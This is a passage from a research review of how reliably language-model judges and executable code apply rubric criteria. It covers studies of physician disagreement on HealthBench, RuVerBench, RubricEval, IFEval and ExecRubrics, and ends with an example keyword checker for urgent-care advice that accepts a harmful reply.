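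Raters can also apply the same wording differently to different sets of outputs. A scale for how engaging a chatbot's reply is had identical text for two sets of conversations. The judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the raters on one set and at most 0.31 below on the other, perhaps because the raters compared each reply with others in its set. Reading a criterion literally can also make a judge more lenient than the raters. Another criterion covered only whether a reply was understandable, however badly formed, yet raters tended to fail replies that contradicted themselves. For example, two of three raters failed a reply whose speaker says they don't watch a programme "but" don't really watch it, while every judge in the Jev comparison passed it.

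Rao and Callison-Burch call this account exploratory, since they inferred the conventions from the judges' errors. They can't tell whether those errors come from literal reading, from habits that models share through training, or from a reluctance to award top marks. The Decider is a serious exception to the account. It received the same texts, but in one of its two modes it matched the essay labels 51.0 percent of the time, almost exactly the raters' rate, and nobody has explained why. Rao and Callison-Burch may also have introduced some of the omissions themselves, because they wrote their own versions of the rating criteria and only checked the essay version against what the raters had read. A good test would be to give the judges sample essays for each level, or to give untrained people the text of the criteria alone and see whether they also score low.

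The judges tend to share the misreading, whatever its cause. On all seven sets with rating scales, they agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on Jev's most confident errors in those sets, the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts. If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated about half.

### Random variation

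A judge model can also change its verdict when it grades the same answer by the same criterion again. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a parameter called temperature sets how much. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents the resulting inconsistency across several kinds of text generation. In Rao and Callison-Burch's spot check, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which runs only at temperature 1, gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 pairs. About 3 percent of Jev's verdicts changed at least once in five passes over a set of chemistry answers. None of the Decider's verdicts changed in a single repeat run a few minutes later.

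Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the deliberate randomness, but some verdicts still change between runs. In *Prosa*, a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese conversations, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) treat this as a fault in the criterion. They ran GPT-4.1 three times at temperature 0 on one model's answers and discarded every criterion whose verdict changed. Together with filters for other faults, this removed 34.9 percent of the 12,920 criteria. Unanimous agreement among three different judges then fell from 87.6 to 83.8 percent of verdicts, mainly because another filter had removed the criteria that every model passed. Discarding criteria on which one judge is inconsistent therefore doesn't ensure that different judges will agree on the rest.

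People can also judge the same case differently the second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

### What physicians' verdicts on HealthBench show

Borgohain and Mariathas ran the largest test of which causes of disagreement matter, analysing the 60,896 physician verdicts on HealthBench's consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases.

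Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria in how often answers met them accounted for 15.8 percent. Neither explained the other 81.8 percent. Criterion identity explained 3.6 to 3.9 percent of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, depending on how disagreement was measured, or 6.9 percent in a model that assumes a continuous scale underneath the yes-or-no outcome. So knowing the criterion helps predict whether an answer passes but does little to predict whether physicians will agree about it.

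Several other explanations also accounted for little of the disagreement. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly. A statistical model that used numerical representations of the full text predicted disagreement no better than chance, and one that used simple features such as length did only slightly better. Three factors had a detectable effect.

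Evaluative wording was one source of disagreement. Three language models classified the component criteria as factual, procedural or normative, meaning that they call for a judgement of what is good. An increase of one standard deviation in the normative share raised the odds of a dispute by about 22 percent. Criterion length had no significant effect, although the texts range from 7 to 481 words. Wording and length together explained only 1.2 percent of the variation in disagreement. The three models agreed only moderately on which criteria were normative, so the measure is noisy and probably understates the effect of wording.

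The quality of the answer also predicted disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 38.5 percent of cases in the group of answers with the lowest pass rates, but on only 1.9 percent where the pass rate was above 94 percent. The fitted curve shows disagreement peaking between the extremes. Part of this pattern is automatic, because split verdicts pull a pass rate towards the middle. When Borgohain and Mariathas calculated the pass rate without the case in question, quality still predicted disagreement but explained only 3.0 percent of it.

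The clearest factor was missing context. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | reference group |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or unclear phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

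The odds of a dispute were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, but no higher when the medical question had no settled answer. A plausible reason is that physicians can agree that an answer should express uncertainty when the evidence is mixed. But if a parent asks for a dose without giving the child's weight, one physician may assume a typical child while another considers any dose unsafe. The comparison doesn't adjust for which criteria the physicians applied, so any difference in criteria between the groups may explain some of the gap.

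### Why the small shares don't clear the wording

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that disagreement is largely structural and that better rubrics alone won't raise the maximum level of agreement, but this conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports.

The model has no term for the case, so its 81.8 percent remainder also includes differences between answers that the physicians agreed about. The published figures allow a rough correction. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22 percent of the time, and the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 61 percent of the total comes from disagreement and 39 percent from differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

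| Source of variance | Published model | With a part for the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians' strictness | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Agreed differences between cases | in the remainder | about 23% |
| Remainder | 81.8% | about 59% |

More than a quarter of the published remainder is therefore not disagreement. The corrected figures imply that chance-corrected agreement among physicians is just under 0.4, close to the 0.375 that Han and Kim found among judge models on a sample of the same data.

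The 3.6 to 6.9 percent figure is also compatible with large differences between criteria. Suppose physicians dispute 14.5 percent of cases under half of the criteria and 30.5 percent under the other half. The average is 22.5 percent, and the standard deviation between criteria is 8 points. The variance between criteria is therefore 0.08², or 0.0064. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome at 22.5 percent is 0.225 × 0.775, or 0.174. Criterion identity would then explain only 3.7 percent of the variance, although one half of the criteria causes about twice as many disputes as the other. If an author could rewrite the worse half to match the better half, disputes would fall by about a third. The share is small because most individual cases end in agreement even under a bad criterion, and nobody can predict which ones won't.

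The missing-context result is an example of this from real data. Missing context explains only 3.4 percent of the variation, but if conversations with missing context were disputed as often as those with no uncertainty, the dispute rate in the tagged sample would fall from 19.2 to 13.3 percent, again by almost a third.

The choice of criteria also limits the study. Physicians had already validated the 34 consensus criteria, which presumably removed many of the worst wordings. The thousands of criteria written for single conversations did not go through this shared validation and may vary much more. About 70 percent of the component criteria were normative, which left few plainly factual ones for comparison.

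Some of the effect of wording could also be counted as an effect of the case. Graders agree on whether an answer "appropriately recommends urgent care" when it says to call an ambulance at once, but disagree when it says to wait an hour and then go to an emergency department. The disagreement comes from the vague word "appropriately", but it is counted in the variance model as an effect of the case because the same criterion was easy to apply to the first answer. Borgohain and Mariathas name such interactions between wording and case as the likely reason the remainder is so large.

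To measure the effect of wording directly, researchers would have to rewrite criteria and have physicians grade the same answers again. The closest experiment so far is Han and Kim's, which used judge models instead of physicians. Rewriting the criteria raised the models' agreement with each other but not their agreement with people. No physician graded a HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

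### When a split verdict is worth keeping

A split verdict is sometimes the correct result rather than a defect to repair, and forcing it into a single label destroys information. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues for this view. It separates three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in how people interpret the task, lapses of attention, and the effect of making people choose one option when they think more than one is reasonable. Researchers would want to preserve only the first, because only it reflects the criterion and the output.

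The third source causes the most harm when researchers choose a judge model. Imagine that 100 physicians grade the reply that tells a patient to wait an hour. Thirty think only "met" is right, 30 think only "not met" is right, and 40 would accept either. If those 40 all choose "met", the count is 70 to 30, the same as if 70 physicians were sure of "met" and 30 were sure of "not met", so nobody can infer the opinions from the count. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this holds in general, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the options cover every combination of verdicts that a rater might accept. In the first case, a judge model that returns "not met" is marked wrong because it disagrees with the majority, although 70 of the 100 physicians would accept its verdict.

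Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Each rater had chosen only one option, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who did not choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. When they assumed 30 percent, the usual method, which selects the judge that best matches the majority, chose one that made the same decisions as people on 55 percent of comments, while another judge did so on 84 percent. When they assumed 20 percent or less, the usual method chose the right judge. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and finds that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31 percent worse than an alternative.

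Their remedy is to let graders mark every verdict they find reasonable, or to add an "either" option to the form. In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

Capturing the range of opinion also requires enough graders. In *Forest vs Tree*, a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) examined how to balance the number of items against the number of raters per item when the total number of ratings is fixed. They fitted a simulator to human ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. They used it to generate a reference set of ratings and ratings for two simulated models, one that followed the same distribution as the reference and one with added noise. They then tested how reliably each combination of items and raters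 per item could tell the two models apart.

The best number of raters per item depended on the measure. To test whether a model matched the majority, one or two raters per item were enough in most datasets, and further ratings were more useful on new items. To test how closely the model's answers matched the full spread of human answers, the best designs had between 40 and 240 raters per item. The measures differ because a model that says "toxic" 90 percent of the time matches the majority of a group in which 60 percent say "toxic", but not the group's spread of answers. Korn and Welty's (2026) summary for Google, *Building better AI benchmarks*, concludes that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

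That rule is tentative. For toxicity, the best design had 120 raters per item but a total of only 1,000 ratings, enough for about eight comments, which is far too few to cover the variety of a real benchmark. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval on the same measure instead of the strongest significance test, the best number of raters per item on the real datasets was between one and eight. They have not checked the results on newly collected ratings, and none of the datasets uses rubrics. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), supports using more raters. When its simulations tracked each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters for one measure rose from 40 to 100 on the chatbot safety data and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data.

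In HealthBench, 94.1 percent of cases have exactly two graders, which is too few to show whether the 22.5 percent disagreement rate is spread across all cases or concentrated in some. If physicians split 87 to 13 on every case, two picked at random would disagree about 22.5 percent of the time. The rate would be the same if physicians were evenly divided on 45 percent of cases and unanimous on the rest. A majority verdict would be a sensible reference label for almost every case in the first situation, but almost half of the cases in the second would have no correct label.

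## The case that well-written free-text criteria are reliable enough

Defenders of free-text criteria argue that a judge model is reliable enough if it agrees with a physician as often as a second physician would, because physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *ClinConsensus* adopts this standard by treating the agreement between two groups of physicians as the realistic reference point for its judges.

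This view also holds that a criterion should leave little to interpret if it tests one thing, contains everything the grader needs and allows only a yes or a no. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, attributes the close agreement among its judges to criteria of this kind. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, concludes that concise criteria from experts work better than longer versions expanded by a model.

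### Matching a second physician

HealthBench provided the first large test. On its consensus criteria, GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' labels, which is within the range of agreement among the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the figure to disagreements among the physicians, which limit how well any grader can score.

A rough calculation gives that limit. Agnoli and colleagues explain that the test compares the judge with each physician separately, so when two physicians disagree on a case, the judge has to contradict one of them. Suppose two physicians graded every case, disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases and gave "met" in 77 percent of verdicts. Scored against each other, they would reach a macro F1 of about 0.68. A judge that matched them wherever they agreed would reach between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on its verdicts where they disagreed. GPT-4.1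 scored 0.71, so it did about as well as a second physician, as the view requires. But the physicians' disagreements alone would not have lowered its score that far, so it must also have contradicted physicians who agreed with each other.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared three inexpensive 2026 models with the physicians' majority on a sample of HealthBench verdicts. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the majority 70.4 percent of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76.4 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.6 percent. Cases where the physicians split evenly have no majority, so they can't account for the disagreements.

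*JHealthBench-L* directly compares judge models with physicians on a small sample of 412 items from HealthBench's labelled set. Physicians agreed with each other at a macro F1 of 0.728, and judge models agreed with physicians at 0.667 to 0.674. In the paper's Japanese test, two physicians graded each reply against its criteria, and their total scores differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect reply gets 1. A judge model that is only as good as a physician would leave that much doubt about any single score.

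In finance, judge models have agreed with experts more than the experts agreed with each other. In *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three analysts and three judge models graded the same 4,052 report-criterion pairs. The mean kappa was 0.694 between a judge and an analyst, compared with 0.622 between two analysts. This can happen if each analyst departs from the common reading of the criteria in a different way while the judge stays close to it.

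An overall agreement figure can obscure a difference in strictness between judges and physicians. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, found that judges agreed with physicians about as well as with each other. But GPT-5's chance-corrected agreement with physicians (Gwet's AC1) was 0.920 for negative criteria and 0.768 for positive ones, apparently because the physicians gave credit more readily.

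### RuVerBench

HealthBench's consensus criteria are a poor test of careful writing because many of them combine several requirements. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the conditions that the view assumes. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, uses criteria that people wrote or checked for four earlier benchmarks. It contains 2,458 labelled verdicts. Of these, 1,615 are on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The other 843 are on coding trajectories, which average 49,400 tokens and record everything an AI agent wrote, the tools it used and the results it got back.

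Hired annotators and an internal team labelled the whole set independently under the same written rules. They agreed on 90.4 percent of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.808, about twice the chance-corrected agreement among HealthBench's physicians. Peng and colleagues then rechecked every disagreement to settle the reference labels. They measured 18 judge models, and both groups of people, by balanced accuracy against those labels:

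| Grader | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best judge model | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Second-best judge model | 92.2 (Kimi K2.6) | 86.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Median of the 18 models | 90.0 | 79.3 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge scores between the two groups of people on both kinds of output. The comparison slightly favours the people, because the reference labels come from their verdicts. Where both groups made the same mistake, that mistake became the reference label, and a judge that got the case right was marked wrong. Judges also save time. The human labelling took about 500 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per criterion, and few developers could spend that long on every answer they want to grade.

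However, the typical judge on coding trajectories is much worse than either group. A developer also can't choose one judge as the best for every task, since GPT-5.4 was the best judge of coding but came fifth on research reports.

Even when a judge's balanced accuracy is near 90 percent, many of its "not met" verdicts can be wrong. On the coding trajectories, people marked 698 criteria "met" and only 145 "not met". If a judge got 89.4 percent of each group right, it would mark 74 criteria "not met" wrongly and 130 correctly, so more than a third of its "not met" verdicts would be wrong. A developer who used those verdicts to find faulty code would spend much of the time checking code that had met the criteria.

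### How the judges went wrong

Peng and colleagues read the wrong verdicts alongside the models' explanations and found two main kinds of mistake. Some judges passed answers that only partly met a criterion. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, passed a table row that gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion instead of the study title, F-test and industry diversification that the criterion required. Other judges added requirements that were not in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a filter for matches with public code, because the answer did not call the filter a necessary safeguard.

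Explicit wording did not always help. One criterion required an agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output because the user had written in English. In another case, the wording may have been part of the problem. The criterion required the agent to read a file before editing it, and the agent edited a file it had just created. Gemini passed this on the grounds that the agent already had the contents. The reference label is "not met", but a person could reasonably have passed it too.

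The same model can grade one kind of output strictly and another leniently. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional steps as required and to apply rules when their conditions had not been met. On research reports, it often accepted partial reasoning and near matches. Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding and strict on reports.

The three strongest judges mostly made different mistakes. On average, two models' errors overlapped by 16.1 percent on research reports and 20.6 percent on coding trajectories. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that errors come more from the models' own tendencies than from difficult criteria. But if overlap means the number of errors both models made divided by the number either made, unrelated errors would overlap by only about 4 percent on reports and 7 percent on coding, so some criteria evidently cause errors in more than one model.

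Even so, the judges shared far fewer errors than the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison did, perhaps because Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that gave no fixed basis for a verdict.

### Strict prompts, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues tested three choices in how to instruct a judge model, using six models on a fifth of RuVerBench. They first compared their default prompt with a strict version, which requires the output to meet a criterion explicitly and completely, and a flexible version, which accepts equivalent wording.

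On coding trajectories, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The flexible prompt lowered five of the six models' scores. On research reports, no score changed by more than 4 points. A strict prompt probably helps a judge that passes too many outputs and hurts one that already fails too many, so no wording suits every model. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but the scores of Kimi, the strongest of the six, changed more than those of the two middle-ranked models.

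The second choice is how many criteria to put in one request. Batching saves money because the judge reads the output only once. On research reports, batching made little consistent difference, with changes between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding trajectories, every model lost accuracy once a request contained four or five criteria. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria and 35.4 with five. The evidence for one criterion may be spread across a dozen places in a long trajectory, and a judge that grades five criteria at once seems to search less thoroughly for each.

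The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. A fifth of the coding set is about 169 verdicts, of which perhaps 29 are "not met". If the planning category has its proportional share, it contains only three "not met" verdicts, and changing one of them would shift the overall score by about 4 points.

Finally, Peng and colleagues asked each judge the same question several times and took the majority verdict. If a judge is right with probability p each time, three votes give the right majority with probability

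P₃ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a judge applies a criterion correctly with probability 0.8, the majority of three independent votes is correct with probability 0.90. Voting makes a judge that usually misreads the criterion less accurate, with a probability of 0.2 falling to 0.10. Five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on coding trajectories by 4.3 points, but no model gained more than 1.2 points on research reports. Most of the benefit came within three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points with nine votes because it was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and voting removed its occasional correct verdicts on them.

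### Why a repeatable verdict can still be wrong

Voting helps so little because strong judges are already consistent. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers to questions about codebases five times each. All five verdicts matched on 99.2 percent of 510 items. The judge received one criterion at a time. Three experts had reviewed the criteria beforehand and removed any that at least two considered invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous.

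The judge's instructions for refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does, also include rules for cases where graders could disagree. A criterion with several conditions fails if any one of them fails. If a criterion lists examples after "such as", meeting one is enough. Rules like these may contribute as much to agreement as the criteria do. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the agreement to atomic and self-contained wording, which is plausible but untested because they had no looser set of criteria for comparison.

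Verdicts that barely change between runs can still be wrong. Measured against 200 human verdicts, Opus 4.5 had a kappa of 0.88 and a macro F1 of 0.94. That means about a dozen disagreements, if "met" and "not met" were about equally common. Fewer than one verdict in a hundred varied between runs, so most of those disagreements would probably recur every time.

Different judges also reach different verdicts. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 graded the same coding answers, pairwise kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. In *Rubricon* (2026), three judges graded the same HealthBench replies against the physicians' criteria, and the average score was 0.74 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.68 with GPT-5 mini and 0.57 with Claude Sonnet 5.

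Batching criteria also reduces repeatability. Luan and colleagues put all the criteria for a financial report, about a hundred, in one request and ran it three times. The verdicts differed between runs on 9.0 percent of items. The rate was 10.0 percent for criteria about insight and 6.9 percent for criteria about following instructions.

### Two possible verdicts or three

People who hold this view favour yes-or-no verdicts over partial credit, and they usually cite Sharma and colleagues. Nine experts graded 303 research reports, choosing among "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied". Measured against the experts' verdicts, three judge models reached a macro F1 of 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good reports from bad ones.

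The two ranges are not directly comparable. Macro F1 averages over the classes, and a grader that guessed among equally common verdicts would score 0.50 with two classes but 0.33 with three. The judges also never answered a yes-or-no question for the two-level figure. Sharma and colleagues counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" afterwards, which removes every disagreement between those two levels. An invented set of 100 verdicts shows how much this can matter:

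| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially satisfied | Judge: not satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert: satisfied | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Expert: partially satisfied | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Expert: not satisfied | 0 | 7 | 23 |

The macro F1 is 0.69 with three levels and 0.90 if we merge the lower two. That gap is as large as the one Sharma and colleagues found, although nobody changed a verdict. Yes-or-no questions may well be easier to answer consistently, but a fair test would involve giving graders both kinds of question and comparing chance-corrected agreement.

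Sharma and colleagues' experiment on wording gives the view better support. Adding short examples to a criterion raised two-level macro F1 by 1 to 3 points. When a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, the score fell by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant. If so, the experts' verdicts on the original wording no longer applied, and the score fell because the requirements had changed, not necessarily because the new text was harder to apply.

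### Ambiguous and disputed criteria

The strongest results come from criteria that had already been filtered. Before labelling, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that asked for a subjective preference, depended on missing information, combined several independent conditions or could not be judged from the available evidence. They judged about 6 percent to be ambiguous or unverifiable. A defender can reply that "well-written" means criteria that pass such a filter, and that 6 percent is a small loss.

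The share could be much higher elsewhere. Many of HealthBench's consensus criteria would break the rule against combined conditions. A rubric writer could split those, but graders would still have to interpret "appropriately recommends urgent care". Deleting that criterion would make the remaining verdicts more reliable, but the rubric would no longer cover something the physicians wanted to measure.

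Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, took the opposite approach and collected criteria that judges dispute. They started with 20,685 criteria for whether a model's answer follows its instructions, and selected and labelled cases in three steps:

1. Four judge models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2) graded each answer against its full list of criteria in one pass. Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
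2. The same models graded the remaining criteria one at a time and gave reasons. The 2,034 cases on which they now agreed became the easy set, with the shared verdict as the label.
3. Two more models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the reasons for the cases still in dispute. The 1,452 cases on which these two agreed became the hard set, again with the shared verdict as the label. Pan and colleagues discarded the rest.

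Four other judges took both tests, and all of them scored much lower on the hard set:

| Judge model | Easy set, balanced accuracy | Hard set, balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |

GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, did little better than chance on the hard set. Those cases are about 7 percent of the criteria that Pan and colleagues started with, so the result applies to the contested criteria in a rubric, not to the average one.

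The selection also lowers some scores by design. The first four judges split on every hard case, so at most three of them were right on a 3–1 split and only two on a 2–2 split. Their average accuracy in those runs therefore can't exceed 75 percent, however good they are in general. GPT-4.1 scored 63.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7 when Pan and colleagues tested them on the hard set, but those scores don't show how well either model performs on ordinary criteria.

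Another problem is that models produced the labels. o3 has the highest score on the hard set, 84.8, but it helped decide the labels it is scored against. When people checked 160 labels from both sets, they agreed with 85 percent. If 15 percent of the hard labels are wrong and a judge's mistakes are unrelated to those errors, a perfect judge would score only about 85. GPT-4o's 56.0 would correspond to a true accuracy of about 59 percent, so label errors would explain little of its low score. Gemini 3 Pro's 83.0 would correspond to about 97 percent, but its score could mean either that it handles disputed criteria almost perfectly or that it shares the mistakes of the models that wrote the labels.

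The way the benchmark was built also makes it harder to interpret the finding that judges do better with one criterion at a time. On a sample from both sets, GPT-4.1 scored 63.4 when it graded the whole list without giving reasons, and 82.2 when it graded each criterion separately with reasons. But cases were included in the benchmark because grading whole lists had produced split verdicts, and GPT-4.1's separate verdicts helped define the easy labels. Qwen2.5-32B, which wasn't used for the labelling, also improved, from 61.0 to 77.4.

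In another test, which did not depend on the labels, three judges graded one model's answers on a different benchmark. Their scores ranged from 55 to 80 percent when they graded whole lists of criteria at once without giving reasons, but only from 62 to 74 percent when they graded each criterion separately and gave reasons.

Newer models have since replaced those on both leaderboards. RuVerBench's scores date from April and May 2026, and the most recent judges on the RubricEval hard set are from the Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 generation. Newer judges may do better on disputed criteria, but the results on HealthBench's labels are a reason not to assume they will.

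The type of criterion also does little to identify the disputed cases in advance. Pan and colleagues sorted the criteria into 13 types and singled out persona and format as consistently difficult. One persona criterion, that a reply fit a painfully shy 11-year-old girl, could not be reworded into a simple check. Yet the four judges' accuracy on persona criteria was at most 6.4 points below their overall accuracy, and GPT-4o's was slightly above it. Format criteria, such as whether a text follows a required structure, were also slightly harder than average for three of the four judges. Pan and colleagues suggest checking those with fixed rules instead of a model.

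## The case for criteria that a computer can execute

Fixed rules suit format criteria because a program can count paragraphs or find a heading without interpreting anything. Some researchers want to extend this to much more of a rubric with executable criteria, which are written as code and return the same verdict every time they run on the same input. Somebody still has to decide what "appropriately" or "briefly" means, but they decide before grading starts, and anyone who reads the code can see what they decided. If they got it wrong, they can change a line and regrade every past answer with almost no effort. A judge model is harder to correct, since the strict prompt that helped one judge on RuVerBench made another less accurate.

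### From word counts to unit tests

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the standard benchmark of this kind. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction, such as writing 450 to 500 words or using no commas, and a short program checks whether the response follows each one.

Even these instructions are sometimes hard to check. A model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" might put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type would make an exact text match fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which accepts an answer if it passes in any of eight versions, made by keeping or removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line. This can cause the opposite error, since an answer over the word limit can pass once its first line is removed. The choice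 of score made little difference for GPT-4, which followed 83.6 percent of instructions by the strict score and 85.4 percent by the loose one.

A bigger problem is that models can learn the particular checks. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called IFBench, with 58 new types of checkable instruction. One requires a response to contain two statements for every question. Many leading models of the time scored above 80 percent on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent on IFBench. The IFEval verdicts may all have been correct, but the scores overstated how well the models followed precise instructions in general. Most benchmarks of this kind also still focus on English, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026).

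Programmers have long checked their work with unit tests, which run a piece of software and compare the result with the expected one. SWE-bench (2023) uses such tests as criteria for AI systems that repair real software. Researchers have also used code to check the requirements it can and a judge model to grade the rest. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) splits the grading by benchmark, using code for IFEval and IFBench and GPT-4o mini for a benchmark that includes style and content.

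### How ExecRubrics works

In ExecRubrics, Dhole and colleagues use code even for criteria such as "accuracy" and "emotional appeal". The method has four steps:

1. Researchers write a one-sentence definition of each criterion, which applies to the whole benchmark. They used five criteria for HealthBench, five for HelpSteer, a set of rated chatbot answers, and 14 for ArgQuality, a set of short arguments on disputed questions.
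2. A language model reads the definitions once and writes a Python function for each criterion. The function takes the user's question and an answer, and returns a number of points, the maximum available and the reasons.
3. The function may call text-analysis tools. Dhole and colleagues tried plain Python, Python with two popular language-processing libraries, and Python with a wider set of tools that measure readability or detect medical warning signs, for example.
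4. A program adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total.

The formula is

score = Σ pᵢfᵢ ÷ Σ max(pᵢ, 0)mᵢ

where fᵢ is the number of points that function i returns, mᵢ is the maximum it can return, and pᵢ is the weight of the criterion. Every weight was 1 in the experiments. In one HealthBench version, for instance, each of the five functions awards up to 20 points, for a total out of 100.

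Grading is fast because no model runs after the second step. The quickest set of programs averaged 0.009 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for the judge model that applied the free-text criteria.

Code can also express rules that a list of points cannot. If a user mentions a penicillin allergy, a program can add checks that reward safe alternatives and penalise recommending amoxicillin without a warning. It could also give zero to any reply that fails to recommend urgent care when the patient needs it, however good the rest is.

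A program can also apply the same logic to a judge model's verdicts, so this advantage is not limited to executable criteria. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) did this for the benchmark ComplexBench, where an answer that fails one requirement automatically fails every requirement that depends on it. With this rule, the scores agreed with people's comparisons of two answers 61.4 percent of the time, up from 57.4 percent.

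### What the generated code checks

GPT-5.5's function for "cogency" is supposed to measure how well an argument's premises support its conclusion, but nothing in it tests this. It awards points for having at least 40 words, for sharing words with the question, and for containing expressions such as "therefore", "because", "for example" and "however". It also searches for strings of letters instead of whole words, so the "so" in "person" counts as a sign that the argument has a conclusion.

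Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy function has a similar fault. It flags an answer as possibly contradictory if the answer contains both "should" and "should not", but an ordinary text search will find both in any answer that contains "should not". Dhole and colleagues noticed another error in the function: its stated maximum is 20 points, but its parts add up to 19.

These mistakes support part of the case for code, since a reader can find the faulty line and correct it. A judge model that misclassified "person" as a conclusion would be much harder to diagnose. But the mistakes also show that code people can inspect can still be wrong. Somebody has to read it carefully, and the 14 functions for ArgQuality are long.

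### The urgent-care criterion as code

Here is a short program for "appropriately recommends urgent care":

```
warning_signs  = ["chest pain", "trouble breathing", "face drooping"]
urgent_phrases = ["call 911", "emergency", "urgent care", "ambulance"]

if question contains none of warning_signs:
    return "does not apply"
if answer contains any of urgent_phrases:
    return "met"
otherwise:
    return "not met"
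```

The program settles one question that the free-text criterion leaves open, which is what to do when the user has no warning signs.

Now suppose a user reports chest pain and an aching left arm, and two models reply:

- **Good answer, rejected:** "These can be signs of a heart attack. Get to a hospital now, and don't drive yourself."
- **Bad answer, accepted:** "An ambulance would be expensive. Take an antacid and see how you feel tomorrow."

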